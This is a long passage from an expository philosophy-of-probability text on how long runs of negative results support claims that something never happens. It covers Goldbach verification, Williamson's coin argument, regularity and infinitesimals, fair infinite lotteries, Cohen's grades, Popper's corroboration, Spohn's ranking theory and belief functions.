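Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has one of the longest all-negative runs. Each even number can count as a trial, and an exception would be a positive result. *Goldbach conjecture verification*, a project web page, reports that a computer search reached 4 × 10¹⁸ in April 2012, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁸ trials without an exception. *GoldbachGPU* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) notes that the conjecture remains unproven.

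| Claim | Laplace | Haldane |
|---|---|---|
| The next even number is an exception | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| There is an exception between 4 × 10¹⁸ and 8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| There is an exception somewhere | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Hardly any mathematician would accept the last two entries in Laplace's column. Haldane's column matches common opinion much better for a wide range of priors. Even someone who began with a credence of one in a million in the conjecture, and spread the rest evenly over the other possible rates, would now put the probability that it is false at only about 5 in 10¹³.

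Both columns assume that the even numbers are exchangeable, but they are not. Llorente-Saguer explains that larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways, so an exception should become less likely as the numbers grow. The numbers already checked satisfy the conjecture by a wide margin. For example, 3,325,581,707,333,960,528 is the sum of two primes, the smaller of which can be no larger than 9,781. Mathematicians who believe the conjecture therefore have a reason beyond the number of cases checked. De Morgan similarly thought people had reasons beyond an unbroken run of cases for trusting a law of nature.

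The credence is also hard to interpret. If the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, the rules of probability require a credence of 1 in it, no matter how many cases anyone has checked. Someone with a credence of 0.999 has therefore not worked out all the consequences of what they accept.

### "Never" in a ranking

A person can hold a definite view about "never" without assigning it a weight. They may be less confident in "never" than in any claim about a finite number of further trials, but more confident in it than in an impossibility, such as a trial being both positive and negative. The table shows three sets of credences after ten negative results.

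| Claim | Laplace | Prior weight 0.01 on "never" | Prior weight 0.5 on "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next trial will be negative | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.993 |
| The next 11 will be negative | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.958 |
| The next 1,000 will be negative | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.918 |
| "Never" | 0 | 0.100 | 0.917 |
| An impossibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns fit this person's ranking, however many trials the finite claims cover. Laplace's column doesn't, because it gives "never" the same value as the impossibility. That remains true after every run, so the column can't represent the judgment that 1,000 negatives support "never" more than 10 do. Most people make that judgment, and can make it without numbers, which is a reason to reject the uniform prior for such cases.

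The ranking does not single out either of the other two columns, or any weight between 0 and 1, but a further comparison can: when does the person first become as confident in "never" as in "sometimes"? If this happens after 98 negatives, and they consider all rates equally likely given "sometimes", their prior credence in "never" was 1 in 100. If it happens after 998, it was 1 in 1,000. But if they expected a rate of about 1 in 11 given "sometimes", and spread their credence as in the earlier comparison, reaching even odds after 98 negatives implies a prior of about 0.085. The number of negatives needed to reach even odds therefore measures the weight on "never" only if the person's opinion about the other rates is already known.

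## Endless runs of negative results

When the rate is unknown, a person can avoid a zero credence in "never" by putting some of their prior on a rate of exactly 0. They can't do this when the rate is known and above zero. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and heads counts as a positive result. As with Popper's independent trials, the probability of n tails in a row shrinks towards zero as n grows, so "never" has probability zero.

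A fair coin tossed endlessly could land tails every time, even though that sequence has probability zero. Every other endless sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero, and one of these sequences will happen. Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, treats endless coin tosses as a case in which every possible future has zero probability beforehand, and looks for new notions of possibility to describe it. More evidence doesn't help, since someone who is certain that the coin is fair learns nothing about it from the tosses.

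### Regularity and infinitesimals

Many philosophers find it odd to have the same credence in "never" as in an impossibility, such as a toss that lands both heads and tails. Regularity is the principle that every possible claim deserves more confidence than an impossible one. On the numerical version, a rational person has zero credence only in claims they can rule out. The philosopher David Lewis expressed the idea in terms of chance: "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens."

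Lewis and Brian Skyrms also gave two arguments for regularity based on Bayesian updating. Easwaran (2014) sets out both and rejects them in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*. The first is that a Bayesian learns a claim by dividing by their prior credence in it, so nobody could learn a claim to which they gave zero credence. The second is that a claim that starts at zero stays there whatever else the person learns, which looks stubborn.

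Easwaran replies that both arguments rely on defining the credence in A given B as a ratio, the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in B. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi developed theories that treat conditional credence as basic instead. On these theories, a person can have a credence of 1/2 in "tails on every toss" given "tails on every toss after the first" while having zero credence in both claims. If the person learned the second claim, their credence in the first would rise from zero to 1/2. Someone may object that nobody could observe an endless run. Easwaran answers that if people can't learn such claims, it isn't stubborn to keep a low credence in them whatever else turns up.

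Lewis and Skyrms wanted to save regularity by allowing credences to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown that there are number systems, called hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used them in 1969 to give every number between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, points out that their result also covers the coin, because the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 form an endless sequence of two symbols. If each sequence of tosses has the infinitesimal probability ε, the numbers come out like this:

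| Claim | Sequences that make it true | Ordinary probability | With infinitesimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impossibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails on every toss | 1 | 0 | ε |
| Tails on every toss from the 2nd | 2 | 0 | 2ε |
| Tails on every toss from the 11th | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024ε |
| Tails on the first 10 tosses | infinitely many | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

One complaint about the last column is that nothing fixes ε. Pruss (2018) reports in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities* that Alan Hájek and Easwaran object that there is no way to specify one system of hyperreals, so the choice is arbitrary. Howson answers that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah explicitly defined a suitable system in 2004, but concedes that the value of ε in Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction is still rather arbitrary.

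### Williamson's argument

Williamson (2007) argued in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* that infinitesimals can't save regularity. He compared two endless runs of heads, one starting at toss 1 and the other at toss 2, but with a fair coin the same argument applies to tails.

1. The run from toss 1 happens exactly when toss 1 is tails and the run from toss 2 happens.
2. The tosses are independent and the coin is fair, so the run from toss 1 is half as probable as the run from toss 2.
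3. The two runs are alike in every physical respect, except that one starts a second later. They should therefore be equally probable.
4. If x is the probability of the run from toss 1, then x = x/2, and so x = 0.

Step 4 holds for hyperreal numbers as well as real ones, since both obey the same arithmetic. So the probability is exactly zero, and regularity fails.

To support step 3, Williamson adds a second fair coin whose first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's second toss. An endless run of tails on the second coin should be as probable as the first coin's run from toss 1, because the starting time doesn't matter. It should also be as probable as the first coin's run from toss 2, because the tosses in those two runs happen at the same times.

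### The clash without numbers

It might seem that the trouble comes from the numbers, and that a person who only ranked claims could avoid it. But the ranking runs into the same conflict, using the additivity axiom for comparative confidence:

1. There are exactly two ways to get tails on every toss from the second. Either toss 1 is tails too, which is the run from toss 1, or toss 1 is heads and all the rest are tails.
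2. By regularity, "heads, then tails forever" ranks above an impossibility.
3. By additivity, joining the run from toss 1 to both sides preserves the order. So the run from toss 2 ranks above the run from toss 1.
4. By symmetry, the two runs rank equally, which contradicts step 3.

This version doesn't need the coin to be fair, only for heads to be possible on toss 1. Williamson also drew his conclusion for comparisons of likelihood that don't use numbers. DiBella (2022) reconstructs the reasoning in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, and concludes that an impossibility is at least as likely as an endless run. A person who gives up numbers therefore still faces the same choice between regularity, additivity and symmetry.

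### Which premise to give up

Almost all of Williamson's critics reject symmetry, for different reasons. Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the tosses in one run are a proper part of the tosses in the other, and that this difference could account for a difference in probability. Parker (2021), in *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument*, traces the dispute to Williamson's apparent assumption that only an event's intrinsic qualities determine its chance. Williamson's second coin makes Weintraub's reply hard to maintain. If the first coin's two runs differ in probability, the second coin's run must differ in probability from either the one that starts a second earlier or the one that takes place at exactly the same times, but neither of those runs contains the second coin's run or is part of it.

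Howson denies that the two runs have the same structure. One sequence makes "tails on every toss" true, but two make "tails on every toss from the second" true, and one sequence can't be matched one to one with two. In another paper, *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, Howson (2019) rejects a version of the argument that relies on shifting the whole series along by one toss. By a standard theorem, such shifts preserve probabilities, but Howson holds that the theorem applies to the two runs only because their ordinary probabilities are both zero.

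Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Howson compared sets in a mathematical model, while Williamson compared physical events. The run of tails from toss 2 on can be described as "tails forever, or heads and then tails forever", just as winning the lottery can be described as "winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna". But toss 1 has no more bearing on that run than lunch has on the lottery.

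Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers argue in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2018) that Williamson mistakenly mixes two models, one in which the record starts at toss 1 and one in which it starts at toss 2. The run from toss 1 has the same probability in the first model as the run from toss 2 has in the second, but this doesn't make their probabilities equal within either model. Parker accepts the general point about models but denies that Williamson made this mistake. Williamson claims that any accurate model has to give both runs the same probability because they are physically alike.

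Parker supports that claim with an argument. The laws of physics are the same at every place and time, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on its local circumstances, described without reference to where or when they occur. So two events that differ only in where or when they happen have the same chance. Since credences should follow known chances, a person should be equally confident in both. A defender of regularity has to deny one of the first two premises. Thomas Hofweber denies the second, and DiBella questions it, suggesting that chance may fundamentally be a relation between events, so an event's chance could depend partly on how it compares with events elsewhere.

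Parker also discusses a case with only one trial. We mark a point on a circle, then another one radian further round, and so on without end. No two of these points coincide, so rotating the circle by one radian moves the set onto itself minus its first point. If a spinner is equally likely to stop anywhere, the set and its rotated copy must be equally probable, which means the first point has probability zero. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of regularity has to claim that no spinner could be perfectly symmetric.

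Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction shows that infinitesimal probabilities are consistent. It breaks symmetry, but only by infinitesimal amounts, which Howson regards as a more than acceptable margin of error in empirical terms. This is a fair defence of infinitesimals as a mathematical tool, but a weaker defence of regularity, because infinitesimals were introduced to preserve the difference between zero and ε, and that difference is just as undetectable as the asymmetry.

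### Countable additivity and fair lotteries

Countable additivity, an axiom of ordinary probability theory, fits badly with regularity once claims are ranked. It requires the probability that one of an endless list of incompatible claims is true to equal the sum of their probabilities. This rules out a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Each ticket's probability would be below 1/n for every n, so as a real number it would be zero. The probabilities would then add up to zero, yet some ticket is certain to win.

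The counterpart for rankings is monotone continuity. Suppose each claim in an endless list entails the next, and some other claim B ranks at least as high as every claim on the list. Monotone continuity requires B to rank at least as high as the claim that at least one claim on the list is true. Carlos Villegas showed in 1964 that a ranking can match a countably additive probability only if it meets this condition.

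DiBella (2018), in *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability*, showed that, under Koopman's axioms, every ranking for the fair ticket lottery violates monotone continuity. The 2022 paper proves the same using additivity, transitivity, the rule that nothing ranks below an impossibility, and weak regularity, which forbids an impossibility to rank at least as high as a possible claim. The proof is short:

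1. Let B be the claim that ticket 1 loses. For any number k, compare B with the claim that one of the first k tickets wins.
2. Tickets 2 to k + 1 are k tickets as well, so by fairness the winner is as likely to be among them as among the first k. If it is, B is true. So B ranks at least as high as the claim about the first k tickets, whatever k is.
3. By monotone continuity, B should then rank at least as high as the claim that some ticket wins.
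4. But "some ticket wins" is B with ticket 1's win joined to it. By weak regularity and additivity, B cannot rank at least as high.

The 2022 paper extends the result to a random point on a line, and then to any fair lottery with infinitely many outcomes. The general version assumes the axiom of choice and a sufficiently rich collection of claims. The argument also works for the coin if all endless sequences are equally likely. Compare "sometimes", the claim that heads will come up at some point, with "either never, or within the first k tosses". Both include every sequence with heads in the first k tosses. The second claim adds only the sequence of endless tails, while "sometimes" adds many sequences, including the one whose only heads is at toss k + 1. So "sometimes" ranks at least as high for every k. By monotone continuity, it therefore ranks level with a certainty, and "never" ranks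 level with an impossibility.

Philosophers who reject the fair ticket lottery because it violates countable additivity usually accept a random point on a line, whose standard probabilities satisfy the axiom. DiBella argues that they should treat the two cases alike, since in both cases every weakly regular ranking violates monotone continuity. DiBella leaves open whether anyone should accept countable additivity or monotone continuity.

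The 2018 paper finds another oddity when one number is drawn from each of two independent ticket lotteries. Someone who learned the first number, whatever it was, should be at least as confident that the second is larger as that a fair coin will land heads, because only finitely many numbers are not larger than the first. Someone who learned only the second number, whatever it was, should be no more confident that it is larger than of an event with a one-in-three chance, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than it. No level of confidence before the draws is consistent with both.

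These results matter only to someone who accepts weak regularity, so DiBella defends it for comparative confidence. Here, a claim is possible for a person unless they should be certain that it is false. Suppose a person should be at least as confident in an impossibility as in "never". By additivity, they should then be at least as confident in "sometimes" as in a certainty. DiBella takes it as nearly true by definition that anyone who should be this confident in a claim should be certain of it. So the person should be certain that heads will come up, which means "never" isn't possible for them.

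A critic could reply that a person with credence 1 in "sometimes" is already as confident in it as in a certainty, without being certain of it. DiBella answers that this assumes equal numbers always mean equal confidence, which is the point in dispute. DiBella concludes only that rationality doesn't require people to be no more confident in "never" than in an impossibility, which leaves open whether rationality permits it.

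### Ranking claims that all have probability zero

If equal numbers don't have to mean equal confidence, a person could keep ordinary credences and use something else to rank claims with the same credence. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* calls it the "numerical fallacy" to assume that a mathematical representation captures only the distinctions that its numbers make. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, examines three proposals drawn from de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran:

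- Containment: A ranks below B if its credence is lower, or if A entails B but B doesn't entail A.
- Conditional credence: A ranks below B if it has the lower credence given that at least one of them is true.
- Conditional credence without the overlap: as before, but given that exactly one of them is true.

The table applies them to the coin, treating all endless sequences as equally likely. Each entry gives the rank of the first claim in the pair relative to the second.

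| Pair of claims | Regularity, additivity and fairness | Containment | Conditional credence | Without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails on every toss; an impossibility | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Tails from toss 1 on; tails from toss 2 on | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Toss 1 heads; toss 1 heads or tails on every toss | lower | lower | no difference | lower |
| Tails on every toss; heads from toss 3 on | lower | no difference | lower | lower |
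| Toss 1 tails with heads later; toss 1 heads | lower | no difference | no difference | no difference |

In the fourth row, one sequence makes the first claim true and four make the second true, so the conditional credences are 1/5 and 4/5. Containment doesn't rank the two claims because neither entails the other. The last row is a coin version of Thong's counterexample, which uses intervals on a line. Toss 1 is as likely to be tails as heads. Removing the endless run of tails from "toss 1 tails" should lower its rank slightly, but its credence stays at 1/2, so all three proposals fail to capture the difference. Thong suggests that supporters could keep the proposals as sufficient conditions for ranking one claim below another, and accept that they don't capture the whole ranking.

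The ranking of points and intervals in DiBella's 2022 paper gets all five rows right when we adapt it to the coin. It compares ordinary probabilities first and breaks ties by counting single sequences, adding one point for each extra sequence and subtracting one for each missing sequence. In the last row, "toss 1 tails with heads later" scores minus one, and "toss 1 heads" scores zero. But the method covers only claims that finitely many tosses settle for all but a finite number of sequences. It can't rank "tails on every even-numbered toss", which has probability zero but is true of infinitely many sequences.

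None of these methods preserves symmetry, since all of them rank the run from toss 1 below the run from toss 2. *Popper functions and infinite sequences* (Pruss 2013) reports a theorem that conditional credences cannot coexist with symmetry either, even though they need neither infinitesimals nor regular credences. To see why, suppose that somebody tosses all the coins at once in a row that is endless in both directions, numbered …, −1, 0, 1, 2, ….

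1. From the gap between coins 0 and 1, the coins from 0 leftwards are the mirror image of the coins from 1 rightwards. So tails on all the coins to the left is as likely as tails on all the coins to the right.
2. From coin 1, the coins from 0 leftwards are the mirror image of the coins from 2 rightwards. So tails on all the coins to the left is also as likely as tails on all the coins from 2 rightwards.
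3. The run from coin 1 is therefore as likely as the run from coin 2, which it entails. Given the run from coin 2, the run from coin 1 should then have credence 1. But it depends only on whether coin 1 lands tails, so the credence should be 1/2.

The row of coins also weakens Weintraub's reply to Williamson, because the leftward run shares no coins with either of the other two runs. Anyone who wants a credence of 1/2 in step 3 must rank the leftward run differently from at least one of its mirror images.

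Ordinary credences avoid the conflict by giving all these runs probability zero, but then they can't be used to rank a run at one rate above a run at another. Pruss (2020), in *Loading infinitely many coins*, compares infinitely many fair coins with infinitely many coins loaded to land heads three times in four. For any finite number of tosses, an all-tails run is more likely with the fair coins, and after ten tosses it is about a thousand times as likely. For infinitely many tosses, Pruss pairs each loaded coin with two fair ones. The loaded coin has a 1/4 chance of landing tails, which is also the chance that both fair coins land tails. The two endless all-tails runs must then be either equally likely or impossible to compare.

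Someone who uses infinitesimals could object that this arrangement needs twice as many fair coins as loaded ones, and that rearranging an infinite collection can change a probability. That is another way of rejecting symmetry. Someone who keeps symmetry has to accept that "never" is no more likely at a known rate of 1/2 than at 3/4, even though every finite all-negative run is more likely at 1/2.

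## Measures of support that are not probabilities

One crew on the lake lowered 100 nets in a single zone, the other lowered one net in each of ten zones, and every net came up empty. Keynes and Nagel doubted that such results can be ranked, while a Bayesian can rank them either way, depending on the prior. Others have graded support without using the rules of probability.

### Counting kinds of test

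The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed one such system in *The Implications of Induction* (1970) and *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). He called it Baconian, after Francis Bacon, and contrasted it with ordinary "Pascalian" probability. Investigators first list the factors that have overturned similar claims, in order of importance. For the lake these might be zone, season and depth. The simplest test tries the claim under normal conditions, and each further test varies one more factor in combination with the earlier ones. Three factors therefore give four tests, and a claim that passes only the first two has support of grade 2/4. These fractions only rank levels of support, so they can't meaningfully be added.

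"The fish is absent" has passed the simplest test in the waters fished by the crew with 100 nets, so it has grade 1/4 on that crew's evidence. The 99 repeats check that the first result was genuine but do not raise the grade. The crew with ten nets has varied the most important factor, so the claim has grade 2/4 on that crew's evidence.

Cohen's grades also combine differently from probabilities. A conjunction of two claims of the same kind has the grade of the weaker one. Cohen thought that courts reason this way. If a plaintiff must prove two independent points and each has probability 0.7, the probability of both is only 0.49, but courts do not usually reject a case for that reason. A lack of support for a claim also does not imply support for its denial. Before anyone lowers a net, "absent" and "present" both have grade 0, whereas if one had probability 0, the other would have probability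 1.

The list of factors plays much the same role as a prior. A crew that tried every season in one zone would rank below the crew that tried every zone, but the order would flip if season came first on the list. The system also doesn't account for tests that miss by chance. If the fish roams and any net has a 1 in 20 chance of catching it, the 100 nets are far better evidence than the ten, yet they get a lower grade. The grades also can't represent the judgment that 1,000 identical negatives support "it is rare" more than 10 do.

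### Corroboration

Popper, who denied that evidence makes laws probable, held that a hypothesis is corroborated when it passes severe tests. A test is severe if the result that the hypothesis predicts would be improbable without the hypothesis. Popper thought that there is "something like a law of diminishing returns from repeated tests", because each success makes the next one less surprising.

Popper also proposed a formula. Kuipers (1999), in *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences*, gives it in this form, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

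c(H, E) = [P(E | H) − P(E)] / [P(not H) × P(E | H) + P(E)]

The result ranges from −1, for a refuted hypothesis, to P(not H), so a hypothesis with a lower prior probability can score higher. It is calculated from probabilities but is not one itself. The table shows it for "the fish is absent", with a prior of 0.5.

| If the fish is in the lake | 1 net | 100 nets in one zone | 10 nets, one in each zone |
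|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps to one zone, where a net catches it half the time | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.20 |
| It roams everywhere, and any net catches it one time in 20 | 0.017 | 0.496 | 0.15 |

In the top row, the first net provides half as much corroboration as 100 nets in that zone. In the bottom row, corroboration keeps rising with repeated nets, up to the maximum of 0.5. Corroboration therefore ranks the crews in the same order as the Bayes factors did, and it depends on the same opinions about the fish.

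Kuipers proves that new tests are more severe than repeated ones under a fairly general condition. Suppose the hypothesis is that every ball in a collection of urns is black. If it is false, and the share of black balls differs between urns, a draw from a freshly chosen urn is a more severe test than another draw from the same one. For example, suppose one urn is all black and another is half black. Two draws from one randomly chosen urn both come out black with probability 0.625. If we choose an urn at random before each draw, the probability is 0.5625. The first probability is higher because a black ball makes it more likely that the chosen urn is the all-black one, and so that a second ball from it will be black. The roaming fish does not meet the condition, because a net has the same chance of catching it in every zone.

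Popper held that universal laws have probability zero, but Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, shows that Popper's measure is inapplicable if laws have probability zero on any evidence we might possess, and that his definition of testability has a similar problem. One difficulty is that the usual definition of P(E | H) divides by P(H), so it has no value when P(H) is zero.

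Kuipers avoids this by setting P(E | H) to 1 whenever H entails E. If all rates are equally likely, "never" then has a corroboration of n/(n + 2) after n negatives, which is 0.83 after 10 and 0.98 after 100, even though its probability stays at zero. But every law now has the same maximum corroboration, 1, so a bolder law can no longer reach a higher value. Diminishing returns may also disappear, because if the only alternative to "never" is a single fixed rate, each negative multiplies the severity by the same factor.

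### Degrees of disbelief

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has developed ranking theory since the 1980s. It grades disbelief with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus infinity. A claim with rank 0 is one that the person does not disbelieve, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. To believe a claim is to disbelieve its denial. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, sets out the rules:

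- A claim and its denial cannot both have a rank above 0. Both can have rank 0, which means that the person suspends judgment.
- The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks.
- The rank of "A and B" is the rank of A plus the rank of B given A.

The rule for "or" goes back to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed degrees of "potential surprise" in 1949. The rule also implies that someone believes a conjunction as firmly as the part they believe less firmly, as with Cohen's grades.

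When a person becomes certain of evidence E, they discard the possibilities that E rules out and subtract E's old rank from the ranks of the rest. Bayesian updating does the same, but divides by E's old probability instead of subtracting its rank. Spohn also describes more general rules for uncertain evidence. He and Matthias Hild have shown how to measure ranks, up to a choice of unit, from the way a person's beliefs change. So rank 6 is twice rank 3, but nobody knows how to compare one person's ranks with another's.

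Suppose a fisherman has no view on whether a fish is in a lake or, if it is, which of ten zones it is in. He would be surprised to degree 1 if a net missed a fish in its own zone. After 100 empty nets in one zone, he disbelieves to degree 100 that the fish is there. The other nine zones still have rank 0 (no disbelief), so the hypothesis that the fish is in the lake does too, and he still has no view on whether it is. If he instead casts one net in each zone and all ten come up empty, every zone has rank 1 and he weakly believes the fish is absent.

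Suppose that the fish roams and each net has a 1 in 20 chance of catching it. An empty net is then unsurprising even if the fish is present, so it has rank 0, and the ranks of 100 empty nets also sum to 0. The fisherman remains undecided after 100 nets, although the Bayes factor in favour of "absent" is 169. Ranks cannot accumulate weak evidence when each piece is unsurprising on its own.

### How instances confirm a law

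Spohn's *Enumerative Induction and Lawlikeness* (2005) applies ranks to an endless series of trials whose order makes no difference. Suppose a person disbelieves to degree 3 that the next trial will be positive. Since order makes no difference, they disbelieve to the same degree that any other given future trial will be positive. By the rule for "or", extended to endless lists, they also disbelieve to degree 3 that there will ever be a positive result. So they believe that every future trial will be negative exactly as firmly as they believe that the next one will be. By contrast, after 1,000 negatives, Laplace's rule gives these two claims credences of 0 and 0.999.

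The problem of zero credence in laws therefore disappears, but so does the judgment that "next" deserves more confidence than "never", a judgment most people would make without any numbers. Spohn suspects that intuitions against his result come from training in probability.

On Spohn's account, believing a law differs from believing that a generalisation happens to be true. If we find a euro coin with corners, we still expect the next one to be round. If someone believes that all the coins in their pocket are silver and then finds a copper one, they no longer know what to expect of the rest. Spohn calls the first attitude persistent and treats it as the mark of a law. A law's firmness is the degree of disbelief in each exception, however many there have already been.

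Spohn then proves a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem. A ranking corresponds to a set of ranks over possible laws if it ignores the order of results, gives every finite record a finite rank, and never lets one result make another like it less expected. The last condition must be stated separately because, unlike with probabilities, it does not follow from ignoring order.

For example, suppose a person considers three possibilities:

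- a law that trials are negative, with firmness 3 and rank 0;
- a law that trials are positive, with firmness 2 and rank 0;
- no law at all, with rank 5.

Each exception to a law raises the law's rank by its firmness. Subtracting the lowest of the three totals from each of them then brings the lowest back to 0.

| Record so far | Firmness of belief in "next" and "never" | Disbelief in the law that trials are positive |
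|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 0 |
| 1 negative | 2 | 2 |
| 10 negatives | 3 | 20 |
| 100 negatives | 3 | 200 |
| 100 negatives, 1 positive | 2 | 197 |
| 100 negatives, 2 positives | 0 | 195 |

Belief in "never" stops growing after the second negative, and later negatives count only against the opposite law. Spohn proves that no ranking of this kind lets every instance strengthen the expectation of the next. After two positives, "no law" has the lowest rank and the person expects nothing in particular. If "no law" started at a higher rank, belief in "never" would survive more exceptions.

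### Ranks that people give

*What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) reports six experiments that tested ranking theory on people. In the first two, 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory rated their disbelief in claims, for example that a person born and raised in Quebec speaks only Urdu. Ratings could be any whole number from 0 ("not surprising") up to infinity ("impossible"). The median rating for French was 0 in both groups, and the medians for Urdu were 10 and 7.

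Across the experiments, people hardly ever disbelieved both a claim and its denial, except in a lottery. That exception is a problem for the theory, because if some ticket is sure to win, the rule for "or" gives at least one ticket rank 0. If the tickets are all alike, they all have rank 0. Someone who follows the theory therefore can't believe that any particular ticket will lose, however large the lottery.

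People did not generally follow the rule for "or". In the online group, the median disbelief was 5 for "Spanish", 10 for "Urdu" and 8 for "Spanish or Urdu", which should also be 5 under the rule. Go and Anderson conclude that people average the two ranks. This does not favor probability either, since "Spanish or Urdu" can't be less probable than "Spanish". The experiments support the theory's division into belief, disbelief and suspended judgment better than its way of combining claims.

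### Low belief in a claim and its denial

Ranking theory lets a person suspend judgment, but not hold partial degrees of belief in a claim and its denial that add up to less than 1. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, allow this. A person divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, and belief in a claim is the sum of the weights on the sets that entail it. Some of the weight may go to the set of all possibilities, where it supports neither the claim nor its denial, so the two beliefs can add up to less than 1.

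Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their weights, keeping only the possibilities that all of them allow, and rescaling if some of the evidence conflicts. Suppose each net would catch the roaming fish one time in 20, and that an empty net puts weight 0.05 on "absent" and leaves 0.95 uncommitted. After ten empty nets, belief in "absent" is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. Belief in "present" is 0, and 0.60 remains uncommitted. After 100 empty nets, belief in "absent" is 0.994.

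If the fish keeps to one zone, each empty net supports only the claim that the fish is not in that net's zone. After 100 empty nets in one zone, belief in "absent" and belief in "present" are both 0. Suppose instead that one net is set in each of ten zones, and each net would catch a fish in its zone half the time. If all ten come up empty, belief in "absent" is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, because all ten nets have to be reliable to rule out the whole lake.

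A belief function can represent a person's ranking of claims under weaker conditions than a probability function requires. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) lists these conditions for complete, transitive rankings. A claim must rank at least as high as any claim that entails it, a certainty must rank above an impossibility, and the ranking must satisfy a limited form of additivity. Under this form, if A entails B and B ranks above A, then "B or C" must rank above "A or C" for any claim C incompatible with B. In the roaming fish example, "present" ranks level with an impossibility after ten empty nets, but "absent" ranks below a certainty. The limited form allows this combination, which de Finetti's additivity forbids.

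A belief function also gives the lowest probability of each claim across a certain set of probability functions, much like the lower ends of the intervals discussed earlier. But when new evidence comes in, Dempster's rule can give different answers from ordinary updating of every function in the set, so the two interpretations may no longer agree.

### Neutral evidence

In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher John Norton objects to using additive numbers to measure support when the evidence is neutral. He takes up Keynes's example of a book whose colour nobody has seen. There is no reason to favour red over not red, so red seems to deserve probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the three already add up to 3/2.

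Norton keeps the principle that we should treat claims alike if we have no reason to distinguish them, but not the assumption that they must then have equal probabilities. With completely neutral evidence, every claim that could be true or false has the same support, which he writes as *I*. Splitting a possibility into finer ones should not change this, and neither should replacing a claim with its denial. Before any nets are used, "the fish is in zone 1", "the fish is in zone 1 or 2", "present", "absent" and "never" all have support *I*.

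This also breaks de Finetti's additivity, because adding zone 2 as an alternative does not increase the support for a claim, although the fish could be there. Norton describes another option, which Ben Eva developed in 2019, where a person refuses to compare incompatible claims, such as "zone 1" and "zone 2", but still ranks "zone 1 or 2" above each.

Neutral support does not determine how much evidence the two crews' nets provide. Norton thinks that facts about the subject determine this, and that no single logic of induction holds everywhere. In work on repeating experiments, Norton argues that background facts determine the value of a successful repetition, and that repetition may fail to vindicate an incredible result. For the lake, the relevant facts would include whether such fish keep to a territory.

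Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, supports this with an example from Carnap. If every possible sequence of results is equally likely, two negatives leave the probability of a third at 1/2. Carnap wanted people to learn from instances, so he gave more weight to sequences whose results resemble each other. Norton concludes that the learning came from an assumption about the trials, which the probability calculus only expressed.

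### What Bayesians reply

Bayesians can accept that point and use it against Cohen. The rules of probability don't require repeated trials to count equally, or at all. If a person thinks that the fish keeps to one zone and that a net there never misses it, the first empty net in a zone gives a Bayes factor of 1.11 and the next 99 add nothing. On the same assumptions, one empty net in each of the ten zones proves that the fish is absent. This matches Cohen's view of repetition, but it follows from a prior that a Bayesian can state and others can dispute. Norton replies that a framework able to reproduce almost any inductive rule does little to justify one, though he grants that it gives some assurance of combining competing rules consistently.

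Another reply distinguishes two meanings of "support". Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, takes a claim's overall support to be its probability on the total evidence, and its incremental support to be the increase in probability that some evidence brings. Corroboration is closer to incremental support. If a person starts with a credence of 0.001 in "never" and finds all other rates equally likely, 100 negatives multiply the odds of "never" by 101. Their credence in it is still only 0.092, and they need that figure to decide whether to rely on it.

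Decisions also need weights that a person can combine. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lakes and, for each lake, disbelieves to degree 3 that it is contaminated. By the rule for "or", the insurer also disbelieves to degree 3 that at least one is contaminated, so covering 1,000 lakes looks no riskier than covering one. If the insurer instead has a credence of 0.001 for each lake and treats the lakes as independent, its credence that at least one is contaminated is 0.63.

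Belief functions have a different problem. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a claim is true, and a person values it at $100 times their belief in the claim. The person whose belief in "absent" is 0.40 and in "present" is 0 would value the two tickets at $40 and $0. They would refuse both at $45 each, though the pair costs $90 and is certain to pay $100. They would get the $10 profit if they valued the tickets as a package, but then the worth of a ticket would depend on what else they hold.

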